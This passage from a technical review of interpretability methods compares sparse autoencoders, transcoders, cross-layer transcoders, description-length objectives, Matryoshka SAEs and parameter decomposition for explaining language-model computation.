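The individual latents of end-to-end SAEs also do not have especially strong effects. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, took Braun and colleagues' SAEs at layer 6, chose latents that were inactive in a given text, and pushed the activation along their decoder directions. At similar L0, KL-only latents changed the output least. Downstream latents changed it less than local ones for short pushes, but the difference shrank for longer pushes. Lee and Heimersheim had expected the opposite. They suggest that KL-only directions are spread more evenly through activation space, including regions the model seldom uses. They caution that equal L0 may not be a fair basis for comparison. Switching on an inactive latent is also a different test from changing an active one.

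Local SAEs are a weak baseline here. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) found that most latents from standard training had no causal effect on the model's computation. Some recent work therefore measures the two properties separately. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) reports the output KL with all latents in place, following Braun and colleagues, and then how much it rises when the $m$ most active latents are set to zero. This detects dictionaries whose most active latents have no effect on the output. The merged Paris latent would still score high, because removing it damages every prediction about Paris. Detecting the merger requires changing the country and checking whether the continent stays the same.

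## Transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation

An end-to-end SAE can preserve the model's prediction through computation the model does not normally use, partly because many layers may separate the dictionary from its training target. A transcoder has a much closer target, since it reads the input of one feed-forward block (usually called an MLP, for multilayer perceptron) and predicts that block's output. It therefore stands in for a step of computation, whereas an SAE re-describes the model's state at one point.

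### Predicting a block's output

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, keep an SAE's encoder and decoder but give them a different target. If $x$ is the input to the MLP and $\mathrm{TC}(x)$ is the decoder's output, training minimises

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x)-\mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

An SAE at the same place would take $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$ as input and be trained to reconstruct it. This seems easier than the transcoder's task, since the SAE only has to compress its input, while the transcoder has to compute $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$ from $x$.

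Training a transcoder to predict the MLP's output solves only part of the problem with squared error. If the MLP's input varies a lot along a direction that doesn't affect its output, representing that direction doesn't lower the transcoder's loss, so training doesn't favor using latents for it. But the loss still weights each direction of the MLP's output by its variance, whether or not later layers use it. The KL fine-tuning that Karvonen proposed for SAEs addresses this remaining problem, and Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, found that it can also improve the model's performance with a transcoder in place.

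### The connection between two latents

Dunefsky and colleagues wanted transcoders mainly for tracing how latents affect one another. Suppose an SAE before an MLP has a latent for Polish surnames, and an experiment on one sentence shows that it helps activate a latent after the MLP. The experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would do the same, or whether the Polish latent ever fails to activate the later one. The connection runs through the MLP's hidden neurons, and the rest of the input determines which of them are on, so the strength of the connection changes from text to text.

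With transcoders it doesn't. Take a latent $j$ in the transcoder of a later layer $l'$, and let $e_j$ be its row of the encoder matrix. When the latent is active, the ReLU has no effect, and the activation value is

$$e_j\cdot x^{(l')} + b_j .$$

The vector $x^{(l')}$ comes from the residual stream, so it is a sum of the token's embedding and everything that earlier blocks have added. The part of the activation value that comes from the MLP in an earlier layer $l$ is then $e_j\cdot \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(x^{(l)})$. If that layer's transcoder is accurate, its output can take the MLP's place:

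$$e_j\cdot \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(x^{(l)}) \;\approx\; e_j\cdot\sum_i z_i\,d_i \;=\; \sum_i z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j),$$

leaving out a constant from the decoder's bias. The contribution of latent $i$ to latent $j$ is $z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j)$. The activation value $z_i$ depends on the text, but the product of decoder and encoder weights is fixed once training ends.

For example, suppose latent $i$ responds to surnames and has decoder direction $(1, 2, 0)$, and latent $j$ responds to academic citations and has encoder row $(0.5, 0.5, -1)$. The fixed weight between them is $0.5 + 1 + 0 = 1.5$, which can be computed from the two dictionaries without running the model. On a text where latent $i$ has the value 2, it contributes 3 to latent $j$. On a text where it has the value 0.4, it contributes 0.6. If the other contributions and the bias add up to −1.5 on both texts, latent $j$ has the value 1.5 on the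 first and is inactive on the second.

Replacing $d_i$ with a token's embedding gives the token's direct effect on a latent. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which identified it as a surname latent before anyone looked at any text.

The formula covers only the direct path along the residual stream at one token. For paths through attention, Dunefsky and colleagues treat the attention weights as fixed, which leaves out any effect a latent has on those weights. Blocks also rescale the stream by an input-dependent amount before reading it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) freezes this scale at its value on a particular prompt to keep the connections linear.

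A fixed weight may also be irrelevant in practice. Ameisen and colleagues examined the largest weights of a latent that promotes the names of games and found that many connected it to latents with no clear relation to games. With millions of latents writing to one stream, two can have a large weight between them but never be active on the same text. Multiplying the weights by statistics on which latents are active together produced more sensible connections, but those statistics come from data, so the result no longer depends on the weights alone.

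### Fidelity and interpretability against SAEs

Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs on GPT-2 small (about 120 million parameters), Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. For each model, they trained several dictionaries of both kinds with different values of $\lambda$, and measured L0 and the model's loss on 3.2 million tokens with the dictionary's output replacing the MLP's. Transcoders did at least as well as SAEs at all three sizes, and the difference seemed to grow with model size. However, the researchers had tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used the same rate for SAEs, and they acknowledge that better-tuned SAEs might have outperformed transcoders.

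Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *DifFRACT*, though on an image generator, FLUX.1[schnell]. They trained transcoders and SAEs at three depths of the model with identical architectures and training set-ups, changing only the objective. The transcoders' balance of sparsity and accuracy was comparable to the SAEs' or modestly better. Predicting a layer's output from its input therefore seems to sacrifice little sparsity or accuracy compared with copying the output.

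To compare interpretability, Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random latents from a transcoder at layer 15 of Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE trained on the same MLP's input, shuffled them, and judged each from the texts that activated it most. They found a clear pattern for 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents, and no pattern for 1 transcoder latent and 4 SAE latents. With samples this small, those differences are not meaningful. The kind of pattern differed more. Among the interpretable latents, 16 from the SAE seemed to respond to a single token whatever the context, compared with 6 from the transcoder.

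In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) found a much clearer advantage for transcoders, using the same kind of automated scores as Braun and colleagues. All the dictionaries they compared are top-k. In the "fuzzing" version of the score, a language model reads a latent's explanation and judges whether a highlighted token activates the latent. Guessing would be right about half the time.

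| Model | $k$ | Loss increase: SAE | Loss increase: transcoder | Loss increase: skip transcoder | Fuzzing: SAE | Fuzzing: transcoder | Fuzzing: skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 | 71.8% | 83.7% | 86.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 0.49 | – | 0.43 | 78.4% | – | 89.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32 | 1.50 | – | 1.00 | 77.2% | – | 85.7% |
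| Gemma-2-2B | 32 | 1.60 | – | 0.53 | 80.5% | – | 84.6% |

On Pythia-160M, ordinary transcoders harm the model more than SAEs do, which contradicts Dunefsky and colleagues' result for other models. Oddly, they also do worse with 64 active latents than with 32, which suggests that these two figures are noisy. Transcoders with an extra linear term, called skip transcoders, do less harm than SAEs in every row. The higher fuzzing score comes almost entirely from switching to a transcoder rather than from the extra term.

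A good explanation score is poor evidence that the model relies on a latent. Quirke and colleagues grouped latents by fuzzing score, with about the same total number of activations in each group, and removed one group at a time. Removing either of two groups with very high scores had a larger effect on the model's loss, but nearly all the other groups had about the same effect.

### The affine bypass

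A skip transcoder adds a linear map from input to output that is active on every token:

$$f(x) = W_{dec}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}) + W_{skip}\,x + b_{dec}.$$

The bypass compensates for a transcoder's limited rank, where rank is the number of independent directions along which a linear map can respond. As long as the same latents stay active, a transcoder is a linear map plus a constant, and each active latent contributes one direction. With 32 active latents, its output can respond to changes in $x$ along at most 32 directions. An MLP with ReLU neurons is also linear as long as the same neurons stay on, but many more of them are on at once, so its rank is much higher. If an MLP partly rotates or rescales its input, an ordinary transcoder would need a latent for each direction involved, all active together. The bypass can rotate or rescale the input without any latents.

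The drawback is that no latent explains what the bypass does. For a residual stream of 768 dimensions, the bypass has 589,824 weights, none of which count towards L0. Paulo and colleagues leave its analysis to future work, including a comparison with an affine approximation of the MLP. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the reduction in loss a bypass with no latents would achieve. Adding a bypass to an SAE would not make the two methods fairer to compare, because the SAE would then copy its input.

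The bypass has the advantage of being the same for every input, so anything the MLP does conditionally still has to go through the latents. The factorisation also still holds, because an earlier latent reaches a later one through an intervening bypass with the fixed weight $e_j\cdot W_{skip}\,d_i$. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the latents learn important features better when they don't also have to reproduce a linear map.

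The drawback is more serious for interchange interventions. Swapping latents changes only the first term of $f(x)$, while $W_{skip}\,x$ still comes from the base input. If the MLP passes on a city's country linearly, the skip term still contributes "France" for Paris, whichever latents take Tokyo's values. A skip transcoder could therefore reproduce the MLP well and have latents that are easy to explain, but still do badly on RAVEL.

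### Cross-layer transcoders

Similar latents often turn up in the transcoders of several consecutive layers. Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven latents for "Copenhagen" on a single prompt. Their cross-layer transcoder is designed to represent such a chain once. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The prediction for layer $l$ adds up the contributions from all latents up to that point:

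$$z^{(l)} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\bigl(W_{enc}^{(l)}\,x^{(l)}\bigr), \qquad \hat{y}^{(l)} = \sum_{m\le l} W_{dec}^{(m\to l)}\,z^{(m)} .$$

All layers train together. With $y^{(l)}$ for the true MLP output and $w_i$ for all of a latent's decoder vectors laid end to end, the loss is

$$\sum_l \lVert \hat{y}^{(l)}-y^{(l)}\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_{l,i}\tanh\bigl(c\,\lVert w_i^{(l)}\rVert\, z_i^{(l)}\bigr).$$

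The largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained on an 18-layer research model has 10 million latents, an L0 of 88 and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. One with 30 million latents, trained on the much larger Claude 3.5 Haiku, has an L0 of 235 and an error of 21.7%. They then replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model at once. The modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts, which were limited to cases that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Cross-layer transcoders did better on this test than transcoders trained for each layer separately. They also had lower reconstruction error at a given sparsity and higher automated interpretability scores.

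Letting early latents write to every later layer risks making the transcoder unfaithful to the network's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows with a small hand-built network that a cross-layer transcoder can turn a computation of several steps into a sum of single steps and still match the network's behaviour. The loss is lower when early latents compute the results and write them to all later layers than when the transcoder represents the intermediate steps. A latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers has a combined decoder length of $\sqrt{9}=3$, while nine latents that each write such a vector to one layer have a total length of 9. The tanh also levels off, so once a latent is strongly active, more decoder vectors add almost nothing to the loss.

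The evidence from language models is indirect, because nobody knows their true circuits. The fuller write-up on LessWrong, an online forum, reports that the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small often had an L0 more than three times that of later layers. Transcoders that were trained jointly in the same way, but predicted only their own layer, had similar L0 throughout. Ameisen and colleagues recognise the problem in their own example, where the Copenhagen latents in separate transcoders activate a Denmark latent, and the Copenhagen and Denmark latents then reinforce each other over several layers. If the model does this too, the cross-layer transcoder misses it, because it represents Copenhagen only in layer 1.

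### Predicting the next layer's latents

*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* connects the layers in a different way. Its dictionaries first learn to predict the next layer's residual stream from the current one, with 64 latents active. A second phase allows only 32 and changes the target. The dictionary's prediction goes through the next layer's encoder, and the loss is the squared difference between the resulting latents and those the next layer's real activation produces:

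$$\lVert \hat{z}^{(t+1)} - z^{(t+1)}\rVert_2^2 .$$

The last layer trains on output KL instead. Training then moves backwards one layer at a time, with finished layers frozen. This way, information about what matters for the output can reach earlier layers without a backward pass through the whole model. Training takes about 1.5 times as long as training an SAE, and less than half as long as training an end-to-end SAE.

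Averaged over eight models of up to about 2 billion parameters, the sparse-to-sparse dictionaries had an output KL of 0.048, compared with 0.052 for end-to-end SAEs. Switching off the most active latents raised the KL by 0.216, compared with 0.185 for the SAEs. These improvements are small, and on each measure end-to-end SAEs did better for one model. They are still notable because the SAEs read the state they have to reproduce, while the sparse-to-sparse dictionaries have to predict it from the layer before.

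### Faithfulness under intervention

Training on natural text constrains a transcoder only on inputs that natural text produces. Suppose attributes $p$ and $q$ always occur together in the training text, and an MLP responds to $p$. A transcoder that responds to $q$ instead of $p$ still reconstructs the MLP's output perfectly on that text. If an interchange intervention then changes $p$ alone, the MLP's output changes but the transcoder's doesn't. Olah (2025) uses the term mechanistic faithfulness for whether a transcoder computes its output the same way the MLP does, and compares the problem to sorting, where quite different algorithms give the same result.

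Ameisen and colleagues tested this directly. For a given prompt, they built a version of the model from the transcoder's latents, held attention and normalisation fixed, and added back the reconstruction errors so that its outputs matched the original's exactly. They then made the same change in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers, in size even more than in direction. They suspect that the fixed normalisation causes much of the error in size.

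Larger dictionaries reconstructed the MLPs better, but under intervention the direction of the changes was slightly less faithful and their size was much less faithful. Evidently, better reconstruction on ordinary text does not necessarily improve behaviour under intervention.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compare how the MLP and the transcoder respond to very small input changes. They use the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians is only about 0.3. The rank problem again explains part of this low similarity. If an MLP responded equally strongly along 1,000 directions, no transcoder with 50 active latents could score above $\sqrt{50/1000}\approx 0.22$. Real MLPs respond more strongly along some directions than others, so the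 maximum possible score is higher, but still below 1.

Rank doesn't explain which latents produce the match. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a latent a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder closely align with the input and output weights, respectively, of one hidden neuron in the MLP. Neuron features alone also reach about 0.3, while all the other latents together reach about 0.05. In late layers, keeping only the MLP's most active neurons, with no training, matches or beats the full transcoder. Neuron features also make up most of the latents that reappear when training starts from a different random seed. In a dictionary of about 256,000 latents, about 20,400 had a close counterpart in a second run, and 12,600 of those were neuron features.

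They also found that a model with only its most active hidden neurons, plus one trained linear map on the MLP's output, had a lower output KL than one with transcoders, although the neurons left far more of the variance unexplained. The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because the linear map was trained partly on KL, and simple corrections of this kind close much of the gap for SAEs too. Transcoder latents also aren't just copies of neurons. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching latent responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best-matching neuron almost never did. It is uncertain whether the model itself uses such phrase features. Derivatives also describe only infinitesimal changes, while an interchange intervention makes a large change, such as replacing Paris with Tokyo.

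### Choosing a site for the comparison with DAS

DAS usually searches the residual stream, which holds everything earlier blocks have written. A transcoder's latents cover only what one MLP adds. Suppose earlier blocks have written "France" into the stream with a strength of 3 and this MLP adds 1. Even if the transcoder's country latents isolate the country perfectly, swapping them changes at most a quarter of the total. Swapping a DAS subspace in the stream can change all of it.

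Paulo and colleagues point out that adding the identity matrix to $W_{skip}$ makes a skip transcoder predict the whole residual stream. Its output is then comparable with an SAE's, but everything earlier blocks wrote to the stream still passes through the skip connection, so editing the latents cannot change it. For a related reason, Paulo and colleagues could not apply SAEBench's unlearning and concept-erasure tests to transcoders, since those tests need the latents to contain all the information at a position. Cross-layer transcoders add another difficulty, because swapping one latent changes the output of several MLPs, while DAS normally edits one place.

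A like-for-like comparison would therefore apply both methods to the output of the same MLP, using the same pairs of inputs. One method would learn a mask over the transcoder's latents, and the other would learn a DAS subspace of the output vector. The usual neuron baseline is a mask over the coordinates of that vector, but a mask over the MLP's hidden neurons is a more demanding baseline because many transcoder latents resemble hidden neurons. The MLP also has to matter for the attribute being tested. If other blocks have already written the country to the residual stream, even DAS will score close to 0.5 at this site, and a transcoder will have little room to improve on the neuron baseline.

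## Objectives that penalise description length

End-to-end SAEs and transcoders change what a dictionary has to reproduce, but both still reward having few active latents, which can favour a single Paris latent over separate latents for France, Europe and French. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) propose measuring a dictionary by the number of bits needed to record which latents are active and how strongly. Matryoshka SAEs address the same splitting problem with a different loss. Related work on parameter decomposition looks for a short description of the model's weights.

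### An SAE as a code

If a receiver already has an SAE's decoder, a sender can transmit a model's activation vectors by sending only the latents' activation values, which the decoder turns back into approximate vectors. The description length is the number of bits sent. Strictly, it also includes the decoder, but the decoder is sent only once, so its share is negligible for a large dataset. By the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the best of several SAEs with the same reconstruction error is the one with the shortest description length, which Ayonrinde and colleagues call an MDL-SAE.

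If a dictionary has $D$ latents, picking out one of them takes $\log_2 D$ bits. If its activation value takes another $B$ bits, then

$$DL \lesssim L_0\,(B+\log_2 D).$$

Ayonrinde and colleagues compare three codes for GPT-2 small, with 7 bits per value:

| Code | L0 | Dictionary size | Published bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary SAE at layer 8 | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| The raw activations | 768 | – | 5,376 |
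| A one-hot code | 1 | $50{,}257^{128}$ | 13,993 |

The one-hot code has a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, so exactly one is active at a time. Its figure of 13,993 bits looks like a slip. Picking out one latent takes 1,999 bits, which was apparently multiplied by 7, whereas the formula adds the 7 bits and gives 2,006. With that correction, the SAE still has the shortest code, but by a much smaller margin. It also loses 7% of the variance, while the other two codes are exact.

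Ranking codes by L0 alone would put the one-hot code first, because L0 doesn't depend on dictionary size, and a larger dictionary usually achieves the same error with fewer active latents. Doubling the dictionary adds 1 bit per active latent to the description length. For the SAE in the table, doubling shortens the description only if L0 falls from 65 to about 62 or less.

A short code can still be unreadable, as any compressed file is. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require independent additivity, which means that the explanation of several active latents is approximately the sum of their separate explanations. Without it, a reader would have to study combinations of latents, and 25,000 latents form more than 300 million pairs. An ordinary SAE decoder meets the requirement because it adds one vector per latent, but a nonlinear decoder generally doesn't.

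Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that additivity also lets researchers understand an intervention on one latent without considering the others. This is true of the change in the activation vector, but the later layers are nonlinear, so the combined effect of two latents on the model's output may not equal the sum of their separate effects.

### When splitting saves bits

With independent additivity, the description length is the sum of the latents' separate entropies. A latent that is simply on or off, and on with probability $p$, costs on average

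$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. Suppose the activations contain two on/off variables, A and B, each on 10% of the time. A dictionary can have one latent for each. Or it can split them into three latents that are never on together: "A only", "B only" and "A and B". Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly.

Suppose features A and B are each on 10% of the time. A dictionary can use two latents, one for each feature, or split them into three, for A alone, B alone, and both together. If A and B are independent, they are both on 1% of the time. Two latents then take $2H(0.1)=0.938$ bits to describe, and three take $2H(0.09)+H(0.01)=0.954$. Splitting lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19, so the sparsity penalty is lower with three latents, but the description length is lower with two. If A and B are instead both on 8% of the time, two latents still take 0.938 bits, but three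 take $2H(0.02)+H(0.08)=0.685$, so splitting lowers both L0 and description length.

| A and B both on | Minimum possible bits | Two latents | Three split latents | L0, two latents | L0, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 8% (correlated) | 0.680 | 0.938 | 0.685 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The reversal follows from the joint entropy of A and B, given in the second column, which is the minimum average length of any code for them. Coding A and B separately exceeds this minimum by their mutual information, the amount that knowing one reveals about the other. Mutual information is zero for independent variables, so splitting can't shorten their description, however common they are. When A and B are on together 8% of the time, it is 0.258 bits, far more than the three-latent code's excess over the minimum. The two codes are equally long when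 A and B are on together about 2.5% of the time, a correlation of only about 0.16.

Penalising description length separates variables only when they are weakly correlated, because description length measures statistical dependence in the data. This dependence can be strong even between variables that the model uses for different purposes, such as a city's country and its language.

Which SAE is best depends on how cost is measured. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) uses L0 as the cost and studies when the best SAE has latents that mix several concepts, assuming idealised concepts with perpendicular directions. In one example, where an SAE has two latents for three concepts, a latent for A and B together is better than a latent for B alone exactly when A and B occur together more often than B occurs without A. Correlation between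 A and B doesn't determine which is better. If A and B each occur 60% of the time, independently of each other, they occur together 36% of the time and B occurs without A 24% of the time, so the merged latent is better even though the correlation is zero. If A occurs in 40% of the cases with B and never without B, the two are strongly correlated, but the merged latent is worse.

Mencattini and colleagues show that for any dictionary without mixed latents, L0 and the squared error add up to the average number of concepts present. Lowering L0 by one therefore raises the error by one. A mixed latent, like the single Paris latent, lowers L0 without this increase in error. Penalising description length in bits removes the incentive to merge independent concepts, but not correlated ones.

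A different code can help keep a general concept in the dictionary when a more specific concept implies it. Suppose 10% of tokens concern animals and half of those concern birds. Separate latents for "bird" and "other animal" take $2H(0.05)=0.573$ bits. Overlapping latents for "animal" and "bird" need $H(0.1)+H(0.05)=0.755$ bits if coded separately, so minimising description length would remove the "animal" latent. Sending the "bird" value only when "animal" is on reduces the total to $H(0.1)+0.1\times H(0.5)=0.569$ bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that such a hierarchical code is never longer than the code with separate latents, although its L0 is higher (0.15 against 0.10 here). In this example it saves less than 1%, which would be a weak training signal.

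### The test on handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the principle on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained SAEs of different widths and sparsities directly on the images and kept those with a squared error of 0.0150. They then rounded the activation values to about 5 bits, which hardly changed the error, and calculated each SAE's description length from the entropies of its latents.

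Narrow SAEs with many active latents had long descriptions because each description included many values, and their latents were small fragments of digits. Very wide, sparse SAEs also had long descriptions, because each active latent took more bits to identify. Their latents looked like whole digits from the dataset. An SAE between these extremes had the shortest description, and its latents were pen strokes that several digits share. Interpretability researchers hope to find reusable parts like these, but minimising L0 alone would have favoured the whole digits.

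The experiment used description length to choose among SAEs that had been trained in the ordinary way. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest ways to add the entropy to the training loss, but the experiment did not do so. Because the SAEs described images, there was no model whose behaviour an intervention could change. Nobody appears to have published a later test of description length on a language model, either as an SAE's training loss or as a selection rule, so it is still unclear whether it finds latents that a language model uses.

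### Matryoshka SAEs

Splitting has a partial form called absorption. Suppose a dictionary has a general latent for words starting with E and a specific one for "elephant". The specific latent can take over the E direction as well, leaving the general latent active on every E word except "elephant". *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that this costs nothing in reconstruction. Let $f_1$ be the general direction and $f_2$ the specific one, both of length 1 and perpendicular. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the encoder for the general latent can subtract $\delta f_2$ and the decoder for the specific latent can add $\delta f_1$. On "elephant" the reconstruction is

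$$(1-\delta)\,f_1 + (f_2+\delta f_1) = f_1+f_2,$$

which is exact whatever the value of $\delta$. At $\delta=1$ only one latent is active instead of two, so sparsity favours full absorption.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, make absorption costly by changing the reconstruction loss. They order the latents and require the first $m$ to reconstruct the activation on their own, for several values of $m$:

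$$\sum_{m\in M}\Bigl\lVert x-\Bigl(b_{dec}+\sum_{i\le m} z_i\,d_i\Bigr)\Bigr\rVert_2^2 .$$

On Gemma-2-2B, the dictionary sizes in $M$ are 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and the full 65,536. Each dictionary contains all the smaller ones, hence the name Matryoshka. Suppose the E latent is among the first 2,048 and the elephant latent is in the last group. On "elephant", the four smaller dictionaries can't use the elephant latent. If the E latent is active, each misses only the elephant direction and has a squared error of 1, for a total of 4. If the elephant latent has absorbed the E direction, each misses both directions and the total is 8. An ordinary SAE has zero error in both cases.

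With 40 active latents per token on Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE trained on the same data. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per first letter on average, compared with three for the BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less variance (70% against 72%) and took about 50% longer to train, but its latents isolated concepts better on some of SAEBench's tests.

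The interpretability results are less consistent. Bussmann and colleagues found Matryoshka latents about as easy to explain automatically as ordinary ones. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) compared Matryoshka SAEs with a simpler way to get dictionaries of several sizes, which is to sort an ordinary SAE's latents by mean squared activation and keep only the top ones. At layer 2 of Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the activations better at every size, but the pruned SAEs were more interpretable. SAEBench's scores may not settle such questions. Mencattini and colleagues reasoned that allowing more active latents and more error should lower the minimum possible mixing, and checked whether the scores followed this pattern in published Gemma SAEs. The absorption score matched this prediction about as often as chance would, and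 the automated interpretability score moved in the opposite direction in 89% of comparisons between top-k SAEs. However, their theory concerns the minimum possible mixing, which ordinary training may not reach.

The nested loss doesn't penalise absorption when the general and specific latents are in the same group, because every nested dictionary then contains either both or neither. The smallest dictionary also has fewer latents than the 2,304 dimensions it has to reconstruct, and Mencattini and colleagues' argument for merging applies most directly to such narrow dictionaries. The nested loss encourages general latents to stay general, but it has no term that separates two equally general variables that usually occur together. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise concludes that Matryoshka training doesn't fully solve the problems of SAEs.

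### Short descriptions of the weights

Everything so far describes activations, which are the results of a model's computation. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, apply the minimality idea to the weights that do the computing. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), writes all of a network's weights as a sum of components and trains the components to meet three conditions:

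- They add up to the original weights.
- On any input, the few most important components reproduce the network's output without the others.
- Each active component is simple, meaning that its matrices have low rank and it involves few layers.

APD estimates each component's importance from gradients and keeps the top $k$ components. In some experiments it also matches the original model's hidden activations, to prevent the components from reproducing its output through different intermediate computations, as SAEs trained only on KL divergence can.

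APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks with small errors. Apollo Research, whose researchers developed APD, acknowledges that this took a lot of tuning and that some mechanisms remained mixed, probably because of the top-k rule. APD also needs a lot of memory because each component is as large as the whole network.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduce the cost by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, called subcomponents:

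$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

Each subcomponent reads one direction of its input, $v_c$, and writes one direction of output, $u_c$. There can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns, just as an SAE can have more latents than dimensions. A small trained network predicts each subcomponent's causal importance $g_c$ on each input, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by

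$$m_c = g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c ,$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and penalises any change in the model's output. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can be anywhere between off and fully on. A second penalty on $\sum_c \lvert g_c\rvert^p$ pushes the importances down.

Switching off unimportant subcomponents by random amounts discourages splitting. Suppose a decomposition replaces one mechanism with ten copies, each able to do the whole job and each important in a different context. All the subcomponents must add up to the original weights, so something else has to cancel nine of the copies. If training switched every unimportant subcomponent fully off, the output would still be correct and the split would go undetected. With random amounts, the nine idle copies and whatever cancels them no longer balance, so the output is wrong.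 SAE training has no comparable check, because it never switches inactive latents back on.

In a toy network with five features and 20 available subcomponents, the method found the five correct directions and shrank the other 15 subcomponents to almost nothing, according to Goodfire, where its authors now work. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the method to small transformers and recovered the two-step circuit that a toy model uses to copy repeated text. The paper's evaluation was qualitative and limited to particular tasks.

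### Parameter decomposition of a language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* scales the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Its method, VPD, adds masks that an adversary chooses to damage the output as much as possible. The adversary can mask only subcomponents that are supposed to be unimportant. Without this addition, an adversary could find masks that made the model's predictions worse than random.

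VPD also penalises subcomponents that are important too often. The penalty grows slightly faster than the frequency of use, so one subcomponent that is important on half of all tokens receives a larger penalty than two that are each important on a quarter. This favours separating unrelated mechanisms that share a rank-one matrix. The justification again comes from coding, because errors in a frequently used subcomponent affect more predictions, so its weights need more bits of precision.

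The decomposition uses about 10,000 of its 38,912 subcomponents, and an average of 205 are important on each token. The best evidence against splitting is that the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the researchers raised the number available eightfold, from about 19,000 to 156,000. Sparsity and accuracy also stayed roughly constant. Transcoders used nearly all of their latents whether they had 4,000 or 32,000.

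The comparison with transcoders is less one-sided. When each method was trained on its usual loss, VPD degraded the model less than transcoders did at the same sparsity, under three ways of counting active parts. This advantage disappeared once the transcoders were also trained on output KL. But those transcoders did well mainly in the setting they were trained in, which suggests they had learned to compensate for their own errors. VPD did not overfit in this way. Its subcomponents were about as coherent as the latents of ordinary transcoders and more coherent than those of transcoders trained on output KL.

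Keeping only the important subcomponents raises the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about where the original model was after 12% of its training. In the adversarial test, the output KL is 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation and 40.2 after 320, so supposedly unimportant subcomponents can still change the output drastically in the right combination. Complete robustness may be too strict a standard, because an adversary can also add up many tiny, harmless interactions until they matter. The researchers still think much better robustness is achievable.

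The compute required is another obstacle. The network that predicts causal importance has eight layers and a width of 2,048, which implies roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it is used to explain.

VPD also includes an explicit description-length calculation for grouping subcomponents into larger components. Each time one of $k$ groups is important, describing it takes $\log_2 k$ bits to identify the group, plus an amount proportional to its rank. Merging two subcomponents that are always important together saves one identification each time without adding to the description length, but merging two that are rarely important together means describing both whenever one is needed. Here too, subcomponents are therefore grouped by co-occurrence, with the same risk of merging mechanisms that the model could use separately. The researchers seldom used the grouping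 and did not tune it carefully.

They also point out that a short description of the weights in use is only a proxy for a short description of the computation, for which nobody has a satisfactory measure. But parameter decomposition, unlike MDL-SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs, does intervene on the model during training, switching parts off or weakening them to test whether the current output depends on them. An interchange intervention is a stricter test because it has to produce a specific new answer.

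## Tests on networks whose features are known

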